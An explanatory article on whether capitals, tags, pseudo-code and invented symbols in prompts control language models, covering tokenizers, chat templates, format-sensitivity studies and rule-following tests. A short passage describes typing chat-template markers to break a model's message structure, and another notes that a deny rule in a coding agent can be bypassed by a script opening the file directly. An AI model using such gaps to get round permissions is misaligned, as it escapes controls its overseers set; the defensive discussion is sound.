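# Whether special symbols and pseudo-code in prompts control language models

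## How prompt text reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and people steer it mainly by writing to it. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. It includes a question, often a set of rules, and sometimes documents or examples. Many prompt writers believe that a rule's appearance matters as well as its wording. They put rules in capitals, wrap them in tags, rewrite them as program code or replace them with symbols they invented, and expect the model to follow them more strictly than it would ordinary sentences.

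Suppose a developer wants a coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) to leave files alone. The rule could take any of these forms:

- Do not delete files.
- DO NOT DELETE FILES.
- `<critical_rule>Do not delete files.</critical_rule>`
- `IF action == delete_file THEN refuse`
- `⟦Ω⟧ file ⊘ del ∎`

All five versions reach the model by the same route, as text for it to continue. Nothing executes the IF line or looks up the tag, even though they resemble code and a setting. If capitals, tags or symbols have any extra effect, it must come from a step along that route or from software outside it.

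### Tokens and prediction

Before the model processes a prompt, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. It replaces each token with a number from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The same characters can be split in different ways, which gives the model different inputs. Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, gives the example of "https" at the start of a secure web address, which is so common that it usually forms a single token. The model's training data therefore rarely contains "http" followed by a separate "s". If a prompt stops after "http", the model will tend to predict the colon and slashes instead of the missing "s".

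"DELETE" and "delete" are normally different tokens, so capitals do change the model's input. An unusual word may also split into more tokens in capitals than in lower case. But this doesn't show that capitals change what the model does, or that they change it in the way the writer wanted.

From the sequence of numbers the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Vanderbruggen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Thoughts Automaton*, describe this loop as the basic way in which such models operate. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

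P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The rule about files appears in this formula only as part of x. It can make a reply that contains a deletion command much less probable. No wording of the rule can reduce that probability to zero, but the software that picks the tokens can, by restricting the choice to a permitted set.

### The chat template

A conversation also reaches the model as a single sequence, which contains a system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules), the user's messages and the assistant's replies. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly available models, explains where this structure comes from. Developers first train a base model to continue text from a huge general collection, then train it further on examples laid out as messages. When those examples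 pair requests with suitable replies, the second stage is called instruction tuning, and it is why a chat model answers a question where a base model might just add more questions.

Developers join the messages with a chat template, a fixed pattern that marks where each message starts, who wrote it and where it ends. Most of the marks are reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that developers keep out of ordinary text and use in training to show structure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these tokens as carrying structure and no linguistic content.

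OpenAI publishes a complete example prompt for gpt-oss, a series of models that anyone can download. It begins with a reserved token that marks the start of a message, the ordinary word "system", and another reserved token that separates this role from the content. The content consists of a sentence telling the model that it is ChatGPT, two dates, the line "Reasoning: high" and some notes on output. A reserved token ends the message. A developer message follows in the same format, with an instruction to always respond in riddles and the definitions of two tools. The user's message, which comes after that, is a question about the weather in San Francisco. The template ends by opening another message with the word "assistant", and the model's predictions from that point form the reply.

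Without that unfinished opening, according to Hugging Face, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers must also match the ones used in training. Two chat models built from Mistral-7B use different markers for the start of a user's message, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's. OpenAI likewise warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" outside its own format. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that each model family marks the same role, such as "system" or "user", with its own sequence of tokens.

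All five versions of the deletion rule become part of the content of one of these messages, though the person who wrote the rule may not know which one. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. Anthropic says the file arrives as a user message after the system prompt. Capitals or tags in the file do not move it to a different message.

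### Why typing a marker is different

A user might try to get the effect of a reserved token by typing the same characters. Mistral's first tokenizer made this possible because it treated the bracketed labels around each user message as ordinary text, at about three tokens each, so a user who typed such a label could break the template. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains that the company fixed this by adding new token numbers during fine-tuning that correspond to no string. The labels in the documentation are only there for human readers, and the tokenizer still splits a typed copy into ordinary tokens.

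In tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, the encoder by default raises an error when ordinary text matches a special token, as shown in the copy of the code hosted by GeneNetwork. A tokenizer in PyTorch's documentation switches that error off and encodes the typed string as regular text. Some serving software instead converts the typed characters into the reserved token, so a user cannot tell from the screen whether the model received that token or regular text.

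*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) held the characters fixed and changed only the encoding. The reserved token had much more influence than the spelled-out copy on three of four model families, and instruction tuning increased its advantage in every pair of models the paper compared. On the fourth family, Qwen3, the gap was small because the model could infer from the visible text what the marker was supposed to be.

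Giving an invented symbol its own token and a learned meaning requires access to the model's vocabulary and training. *LLMON* (2026) proposes a markup language whose opening and closing marks are unique tokens, which should make their meaning easier for a model to learn, though the proposal leaves open how well its particular choice of marks works. A person typing into a chat window has no such access, so the model receives double brackets around a rule as ordinary punctuation.

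### Four ways a symbol can relate to behaviour

Some symbols are trained markers, meaning that developers used them in a fixed role during training and the model's behaviour came to depend on them. Reserved tokens are a clear example, but ordinary words can also be trained markers. "Reasoning: high" in the gpt-oss example presumably works because that line appeared in the models' training. Evidence that a marker was trained can come from the developer, who knows what went into the template, and from how models behave. The marker should have a strong effect in models trained with it and little or no effect in others. For a reserved token, the effect should also shrink when the same characters are encoded as ordinary tokens.

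Many more symbols carry a meaning that the model learned from ordinary text. Web pages and program code are full of tags, brackets and IF statements, and people have long used capitals for warnings. Vanderbruggen and colleagues observed in 2023 that even smaller models were very good at HTML, JSON and Markdown. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) catalogues features inside models, which are patterns of activity that researchers match to concepts. One feature responds to an opening curly brace as the start of an expression or object in code. This shows that the model recognises the symbol, but not that it will obey instructions written with it. If learned meaning explains a device's effect, the effect should carry over to other model families, since they learn from similar text. It should also weaken when nonsense marks replace the familiar ones, and a plain sentence with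 the same meaning should have much of the same effect.

In other cases, software outside the model enforces a limit that people attribute to the prompt. Claude Code, for example, has a list of permission rules, and Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that the program enforces them, not the model. Instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. The program checks "deny" rules first, then rules that require it to ask the user, then rules that allow an action. Even in the mode that skips permission prompts, it stops and asks before running a command to remove the computer's root directory. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md, by contrast, as context rather than enforced configuration. One can test whether software enforces a limit by deleting the rule from the prompt and checking whether the limit remains. The software's log should also show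 blocked attempts.

Enforcement also has gaps. A deny rule on reading or editing a file covers Claude Code's built-in tools and the shell commands it recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. To stop that, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what every process can reach. A user can find such gaps by reading the software's rules, but nobody can work out that way what a model will do with a sentence.

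The fourth category is symbols with no dependable effect. They may change some replies, as almost any change to a prompt can, but not in a consistent direction. This category is the hardest of the four to establish, because a test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Convincing evidence requires measured effects within a narrow range around zero on more than one model.

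A model may have learned meanings for the capitals, the tag and the IF line. The line of invented symbols may have no effect, but it contains "file", "del" and a prohibition sign, and a model could well infer a meaning from these together. None of the five is a trained marker unless the model's developer made it one, and none is an enforced limit.

### What counts as control

A device controls a model when it repeatably changes the model's behaviour in the intended direction, and still does so when the writer rewords the rule without changing its meaning. A single striking reply meets none of these conditions, and a large effect can also fail them.

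In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules and scored their code with tests that the agents could not see. One agent, Codex CLI, passed 99.0 per cent of the tests without the file and 67.7 per cent with it. It passed them all with a neutral file of the same length, which suggests that the content of the rules lowered the score, not the extra text. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required an extra safeguard against repeated requests, while the other required exactly what the task said, and Codex CLI followed the first. The file influenced the agent, but the file's author had not planned the conflict and did not want the result. Each combination of task and file ran only once, so Dhuri could not say how often the agent would interpret the rules that way.

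The same study implies a stricter standard for boundaries that an agent must not cross. The file would have counted as a control if agents had crossed clearly less often than with no file, and at a rate within ten percentage points of the rate behind a software gate, which blocked every crossing. That standard is sensible for a safety rule, but a smaller, reliable shift would be worth having for a rule about tone or layout.

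To learn whether a device has control, a tester needs to compare it with a plain-language version that has the same meaning. The IF line above includes an instruction to refuse, while "Do not delete files" leaves open what the agent should do instead. If the IF line worked better, the reason might be the code style or the word "refuse". A fair comparison would use a sentence such as "If an action would delete a file, refuse it."

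The tester also needs a placebo prompt, a control that looks like the device but lacks its meaning. For the tag, this could be the same rule inside `<zorp>` and `</zorp>`. If the model follows the rule equally well in both versions, the words "critical rule" in the tag's name added nothing, although setting the rule apart from its surroundings may have helped. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, requires an intervention to beat first no intervention and then a placebo of the same form. If it passes only the first test, İşcan attributes the improvement to the form.

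A test of a fashionable kind of system prompt shows how much the second step can matter. The prompt told a model to write programs in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper, by treating each draft as a conjecture and subjecting it to severe tests. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) gave a very small model 164 programming problems under four conditions, with eight attempts at each problem per condition, for a total of 5,248 programs. A problem counted as solved if any of the eight attempts passed its tests.

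| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The bare task | 34.8% |
| Popperian headings with no procedure under them | 56.7% |
| Placebo: general good-practice advice of equal length | 54.3% |
| The full Popperian prompt | 56.7% |

The bare headings alone produced the full 22-point gain between the first and last rows, and the placebo produced nearly all of it, so comparing only those two rows would wrongly credit the gain to Popper. On a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all four conditions scored between 95 and 97 per cent, which left almost no room for any prompt to help. The choice of rules may also matter little for coding agents. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study in which randomly sampled rules performed about as well as rules that people had carefully selected.

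Finally, the tester needs many trials, because the same prompt does not always produce the same reply. The software usually picks tokens partly at random. Zhan and colleagues point out that runs can differ even when it always picks the most probable token, because a busy server groups requests, which changes the order of its arithmetic. They repeated each test three to five times and counted a difference only if it was significant in every run.

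Chance alone can make a useless device look effective. Suppose an agent obeys a plainly written rule in 80 per cent of runs. If a user sees it fail once, puts the rule in capitals and tries again, the agent will obey four times out of five even if the capitals do nothing. With 15 runs of each version, the shares of runs in which the agent obeyed would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 400 runs of each, about 6 points would be enough. Dhuri had 15 runs per condition at each boundary. Behind the gate, he counted three attempts to cross without the rules file and two with it, and he presents these counts as a description rather than a difference between the conditions.

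## How much changes of format alter results

In several experiments, changing only the punctuation or spacing of a prompt moved the share of questions a model answered correctly by tens of percentage points. Researchers use the term format sensitivity for changes in a model's results when a prompt's layout changes but its meaning does not. People who believe that layout controls a model can cite these results, but nearly all the measurements come from benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers that a program marks. These measurements therefore show how often a model is right, not how well it obeys a rule, and the marking itself can create large differences.

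### The gap between the best and worst format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the best-known measurements in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They used few-shot prompts, which contain an instruction, one or more solved examples and then a new question. Each example had labelled fields, such as "Passage" and "Answer". They used a small grammar to vary the mark between a label and its text, the gap between fields, the capitals in the labels, and the numbering and bracketing of options. They kept the examples and their order fixed, and changed the instruction only where it had to name the options.

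If A(f) is the model's accuracy with format f, the spread is the distance between the best and worst formats tested:

spread = max A(f) − min A(f)

The researchers drew ten formats at random for each of 53 tasks and tested models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. For a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. The largest difference they highlight was 76 points, with Llama-2-13B. They also tested GPT-3.5 with up to 320 formats per task and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

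The often-quoted 76-point figure is a poor guide to what a prompt writer should expect. It is the gap between the best and worst formats on the task where that gap was largest, and such a gap can grow but not shrink as researchers try more formats. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats on the larger Llama-2-70B, the maximum gap rose to 87.6 points. A format chosen without testing will usually score somewhere in the middle. Across 500 formats, the standard deviation of accuracy for a typical task was about 4 points.

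In one extreme example, Llama-2-7B had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. It scored 4.3 per cent with a colon after each label and 82.6 per cent without the colons. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the colons seem to have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

Those scores came from probability ranking, in which the program picks the permitted answer that the model rates most probable. Sclar and colleagues also used prefix matching, in which the program checks whether the model's written reply begins with the right answer. Under prefix matching, the same two layouts ranked in the opposite order, scoring 61.2 per cent with the colons and 33.2 per cent without, so it's hard to call either layout better.

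### One character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made an even smaller change, varying only the delimiter, the character that separates one solved example from the next. They tried 30 delimiters, including the line break, comma, hash sign and question mark. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives the spread in percentage points for four openly available chat models.

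| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The larger Llama was no steadier than the smaller one overall. The same model could be very sensitive on one benchmark and hardly sensitive on another, as Qwen was. Some of the large spreads come from a single character. Gemma's accuracy on CommonsenseQA varied by 16 points because the question mark brought it down to 65 per cent. With the other 29 delimiters, it stayed between 79.0 and 81.4 per cent.

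GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU varied the most, from 78.6 per cent with "@" as the delimiter to 33.0 per cent with "?", a spread of 45.6 points. Some of that spread may come from scoring errors. Su and colleagues could not score GPT-4o like the other models because OpenAI's interface did not supply the probabilities they needed, so they had the model write out its answers and used a program to pick out the letter. Their first program did not read the replies properly, and they wrote another. They report accuracy for each delimiter but not how many replies the new program missed.

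Su and colleagues also found that adding a sentence to tell the model which character separated the examples often helped a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9 to 57.8 per cent, above the 51.4 per cent reached with the best single delimiter without the sentence. The higher average did not always come with a smaller spread, although Su and colleagues describe the result as greater robustness. In this case the gap between the best and worst delimiters grew from 29 to 46 points, though it shrank for some other combinations of model and benchmark.

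In a side experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, further on a public set of instructions and replies, then tested it with the same 30 delimiters. Its accuracy on MMLU varied by only 1.2 points, compared with 16 points or more for larger models in the same family. A small model can therefore be almost unaffected by the choice of delimiter. The extra training may or may not be the reason, since the researchers give no figure for the model before it.

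### Answers the scoring program cannot read

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid marking. A model may give the right answer in a form that the marking program cannot read, and the program then counts this parse failure as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in format A and in format B, and gets 80 right each time. In format A it replies with a single letter, which the scoring program can always read. In format B it puts a quarter of its right answers into sentences that the program cannot read, so it scores only 80 × ¾ = 60. A researcher who looked only at the scores would report a 20-point effect of format, although the model was equally accurate in both.

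Real cases can be far more extreme. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, the same replies from the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3 per cent when the scoring program required an exact match and 80.0 per cent when it required only a matching beginning. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching program found no answer in 97.6 per cent of the smallest EuroLLM model's replies on ARC-Challenge, but missed practically none from the two larger models.

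Parse failures can also make a prompting device look effective. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested models on compressed language. Claude Sonnet appeared to gain 5 points on CommonsenseQA from one kind of compression, but the program could read only 3.7 per cent of its replies in the uncompressed condition. A user who saw only the two accuracies might wrongly conclude that compression improved the model's answers.

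Probability ranking avoids unreadable replies, but it usually compares the probabilities of bare options, such as "B", at the very start of the reply. If a chat model would normally begin with "The correct answer is", every letter is unlikely in that position, and their ranking may poorly predict the answer the model would eventually give. Hua and colleagues therefore treat this method as rigid marking too.

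To test their objection, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They marked the replies in the usual ways and also with an LLM judge, a second language model that compares each reply with the correct answer by meaning. With the usual marking, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ran from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a 17-point range for the judge's scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation over twelve templates. It is probably a slip for 1.7.)

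The ranking of models also became steadier. Among four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the ordinary marking program already checked whether two expressions were equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. A sufficiently careful program can therefore be used instead of a judge.

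A lenient judge could hide real differences, so the researchers had people mark 600 replies for each benchmark, covering 50 questions in all twelve templates. The human verdicts closely matched the judge's. They also showed that at least one template changed whether the answer was right on 27 per cent of the questions, and on 48 per cent in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The averages conceal this instability because gains and losses largely cancel out.

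The twelve templates differed in both wording and layout. If both together barely change the score, ordinary layout changes alone probably don't change it much either. But the templates were all sensible ways to ask a question, so they don't rule out a large effect from something as odd as a question mark between examples.

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured parse failures directly. He put questions from seven tasks into five wrappers, which are templates that ask the same question but request the answer in different layouts, such as a bare answer, a JSON object or a block between markers. Four models answered 200 questions per task five times in each wrapper, giving 140,000 replies. His index is the best-minus-worst spread that Sclar and colleagues used. The table shows the index averaged over the seven tasks, in percentage points, beside the equivalent spread in the share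 of replies that the program could read.

| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The two columns, readable replies and accuracy, rise and fall together. In the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 began 85.3 per cent of its replies with a Markdown code fence, a row of marks that sets off code. The program could read only 2.8 per cent of its replies, and its accuracy was 0.7 per cent. Across all combinations of model, task and wrapper, after adjusting for each, a 10-point fall in the share of readable replies went with a fall of about 8 points in accuracy.

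This supports Hua and colleagues' account of where the large numbers come from, but Mehta cut replies off at 24 tokens, which left very little room for reasoning in the wrapper that asked for it before the answer. The models are also fairly old, and the only large one was the only steady one, so the study can't show whether size or some other difference made it steady.

A parse failure is an artefact only when the test is supposed to measure something other than the answer's form. The JSON wrapper included an instruction not to use Markdown, but Phi-4 still put its output in a Markdown code fence. If the test measures whether Phi-4 can answer correctly, marking the answer wrong because of the fence is a scoring error. But the fence is a real failure to follow an instruction if another program has to read the JSON.

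### The gap that chance produces

Even with perfect marking, the best-minus-worst spread exaggerates the effect of format. Suppose that ten formats are all equally good and that the model's true accuracy is 70 per cent with each of them. A tester scores each format on its own sample of 100 questions. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

The expected gap between the lowest and highest of ten independent scores is about 3.1 standard deviations, so chance alone gives a gap of about 14 points. The best-scoring format would average about 77 per cent on the test, then about 70 on new questions. Anyone who tries ten formats on a small test and keeps the best is therefore likely to find one that seems to work by chance.

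This gap would shrink to about 4.5 points with 1,000 questions per format. It is usually even smaller when every format gets the same questions, because a hard question then lowers all the scores together. Sclar and colleagues used the same questions for every format, about 1,000 per task, so chance could explain part of their 7.5-point median, but not all of it and certainly not the extremes.

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance would produce a gap of less than 2 points across the 30 delimiters that Su and colleagues tested. Their spreads of 16 to 29 points on MMLU are therefore real differences in measured score, whatever the cause. ARC-Challenge has only about 1,200 questions, so the spreads of 1.8 and 2.6 points for two of the models there are weak evidence of any effect. Qwen-2.5-72B's 2.4-point difference in Mehta's study is also weak evidence.

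### Typos, rewording and symbols

The more recent *Brittlebench*, by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), includes two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It separates four kinds of change that discussions of "prompt sensitivity" often lump together. The first damages words, through typos, deleted small words, split or merged words and stray spaces. The second puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. The third adds context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and the fourth rewords the question. An LLM judge checked 2,400 questions with damaged words, the group most likely to lose meaning, and found that 99.8 per cent still contained what a reader needed to answer them.

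The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure uses the most harmful change in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical change.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding symbols | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
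| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to about 21 per cent, matches the effect of padding symbols on Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest performer in the table. For the two commercial models, typos lowered accuracy the most. By default each word had a 50 per cent chance of getting a typo, yet Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 2 points on MMLU. Typos also remove some of the information in the question, so the resulting fall in accuracy is not evidence that brackets or tags influence a model.

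Padding is the closest of the four groups to a pure change of symbol, and it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.9 points and GPT-5's by 0.8. GPT-5's larger loss from rewording is harder to explain. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. But when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its average loss from damaged words fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

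They also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from changes to the prompt. Let pᵢ be the share of prompt versions in which the model answers question i correctly. The total variance then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ across questions

The first part is large when answers to the same question switch between right and wrong as the prompt changes, and the second is large when some questions are harder than others. The first part made up roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

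How many changed answers a quarter of the variance represents depends on the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Flips would make up a quarter of this if the model answered 9 per cent of the questions correctly half the time and its results on the rest never changed. The estimate covers all the kinds of change together, including typos. It also includes ordinary variation between runs, because each version ran only once. Romanou and colleagues therefore present it as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt.

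Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found even less sensitivity in models that reason before they answer. Ku gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with three styles of prompt. One asked for the answer, another assigned an expert persona and a step-by-step method, and the third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 per cent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8. For these two models, Ku showed statistically that the differences were smaller than 2 points.

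With scores this close to 100, a prompt could do little to raise them, though it could have lowered them a lot. QwQ-32B had more room to improve, but its score was just as stable, at about 93 per cent in all three styles. Two small models that scored around 60 per cent also showed no significant difference, but their results were too noisy to rule out a modest one. The three styles differed in wording and persona, so the study tests symbols only indirectly.

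These results suggest that in strong models from 2025, changing the symbols around a clearly worded question lowers scores by about one or two points at worst, if the answers are graded reliably. That estimate rests mainly on the padding test and could be wrong for other symbols. Newer models may be even less sensitive, but there is no good reason to assume that the effect is zero. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of markup languages in which sensitivity fell as models became more capable but did not disappear. Much larger effects are possible in small models, and wherever a program accepts only one exact form of answer.

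### Sensitivity without control

A symbol can change a model's answers without giving the prompt writer any control over them. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, added a single space to the start or end of a prompt and compared ChatGPT's answers on 11,000 items. More than 500 answers changed, but accuracy fell only from 78.6 per cent to 78.5 with the space at the start and 78.4 with it at the end.

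The space changed nearly 5 per cent of the answers but left accuracy almost unchanged, so about as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of the space.

A writer also can't easily predict whether a change of format will raise or lower accuracy. Sclar and colleagues found that the better of two formats on one model was also better on another in only 56 to 61 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. When they changed formats in two steps, one feature at a time, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three formats were in random order. A writer therefore can't count on improving a format by making more small changes in a direction that has helped so far.

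The effect of capitals was among the least predictable. In one task, changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy by 10 points. In another, putting them into capitals raised it by 7. Over 31 tasks, the choice of capitals almost never predicted accuracy on its own. The mark between a label and its text was a better predictor, with at least a weak difference in accuracy between two of the options in 43 per cent of tasks. These capitals were in field labels such as "ANSWER", not in rules that the model had to obey.

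Su and colleagues recommend the exclamation mark and the line break as delimiters, but how well these work also depends on the model. On MMLU, the exclamation mark was the best of all 30 delimiters for Gemma, Qwen and the larger Llama, but third from last for GPT-4o.

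## XML, Markdown and JSON in prompts and answers

XML, Markdown and JSON give a model more information about the text they organize than a question mark between two examples does, because models have learned from web pages and programs what these formats are for. XML puts text between named tags, such as `<contract>` and `</contract>`. Markdown uses simpler marks, such as a hash sign before a heading or an asterisk before a list item. JSON stores data as names paired with values inside curly braces, so that programs can read it. YAML stores data in much the same way but usually uses indentation instead of braces.

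### What a tag or heading can do

Suppose a lawyer pastes a contract and two emails into a prompt and asks which clause the second email disputes. Without marks, the model has to infer from the wording where the contract ends and the first email begins. The contract may also contain sentences that look like instructions, such as "The supplier must reply within five days". A pair of tags around each document marks where it starts and ends.

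A tag also gives its contents a name that the rest of the prompt can refer to. In 2025 Anthropic advised prompt writers to refer to tags by name, with phrases such as "Using the contract in `<contract>` tags". A row of dashes would mark the same boundary, but the writer would need another way to say which document to use.

Markup can also make a prompt resemble a particular kind of document, which may affect the style of the answer, since a model continues the text it receives. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's models up to Claude Fable 5.2, suggests removing Markdown from a prompt to get less Markdown in the reply. This is a reason to expect markup to change the layout of an answer, but not to expect that a heading above a rule will make a model obey it more strictly.

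### What model makers advise

The same guide recommends putting instructions, background, examples and variable inputs in separate XML tags with descriptive names. Anthropic says this reduces misinterpretation but gives no measurements. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends Markdown headings and lists to show sections and their hierarchy, and XML tags to show where a document begins and ends. It also gives no test results. An older guide from Anthropic does give a figure for separate advice about order, reporting that placing the question after the documents improved answers by up to 30 per cent in tests.

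In a 2024 tutorial quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic stated that Claude "was trained specifically to recognize XML tags as a prompt organizing mechanism". It added that, apart from the tags used for calling tools, no particular tag names would improve performance, and it still told users in 2025 that there were no "best" tags. OpenAI also attributes the success of certain prompt formats to how it trains its models.

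Claude may treat XML tags as markers partly because it was trained to, but it was not trained to do so for an invented name such as `<critical_rule>`. The companies' statements don't establish how much the tags help. Measuring that would require comparing them with placebo tags and plain sentences.

### Early comparisons of whole formats

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 on identically worded prompts in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. Each prompt contained a persona, instructions, examples, notes on the output and a request.

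The best format depended on the model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7 per cent with JSON and 50.0 with Markdown, while the newer GPT-4 scored 73.9 with JSON and 81.2 with Markdown. The sets of best formats for the two versions of GPT-3.5 overlapped by more than 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The sets for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often overlapped by less than 0.2.

The widest gap was on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The older GPT-4 solved 76.2 per cent of them with plain-text prompts and 22.0 per cent with JSON prompts, while the newer one solved at least 82.9 per cent in every format. Because only one model dropped so sharply, the cause could well be a parse failure, in which the test program could not run the model's code. The significance tests also overstate the evidence that format matters, because they compare only the best and worst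 formats. The study did not test XML, and newer models have long since replaced all four that it tested.

### Longer lists of rules

*Prompt Design at Scale*, published by Netanel Eliav in July 2026, is more useful for judging whether markup makes a model follow instructions. Eliav asked five models to write short essays while obeying 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules at once. Five rules were always present: a range for the word count, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and no exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, so the results didn't depend on a judge's taste.

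Eliav wrote the rules as a Markdown list, plain lines, prose and a table, and put them in the system prompt or the user's message. Each model wrote 20 essays for every combination, or 960 in all. The table shows the percentage of essays that obeyed every rule, pooled across formats and positions.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
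| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

With 80 rules, only four of 800 essays were perfect, and no format prevented the decline. Some decline is inevitable, because every extra rule is another chance to fail. If a model obeys each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it obeys all N with probability pᴺ. Claude Sonnet 5's score of 93.8 per cent at 10 rules would therefore imply 0.938⁸, or about 60 per cent, at 80 rules. It scored zero, so the rules must have become harder to follow when there were more of them. Some of that difficulty may come from the task, since a long list of required words has to fit within a fixed word count.

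When almost no essays are perfect, counting them can't show a difference between formats, so Eliav also compared the share of individual rules that the models obeyed. No model showed a reliable advantage for Markdown over plain lines. For Claude Sonnet 5, the advantage ranged from −1.2 to +1.2 percentage points, depending on the number of rules. For Claude Haiku, it ranged from −0.3 to +2.1. Gemini's reached +5.1 at 80 rules but was negative at four of the other five counts. Qwen 35B showed the clearest trend, doing slightly worse with Markdown at every count from 20 upwards, and 4.8 points worse at 160.

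Moving the rules to a different message affected compliance about as much as reformatting them, or more. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message instead of the system prompt raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points and Qwen 35B's by 5.1. It lowered Gemini's by 8.7 and Qwen 27B's by 1.8, and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5's. The 1.8-point difference could be chance, because the confidence intervals appear to treat every rule check as independent, although checks on the same essay tend to pass or fail together. These results don't show which message a model follows when the two conflict, because they never conflicted here.

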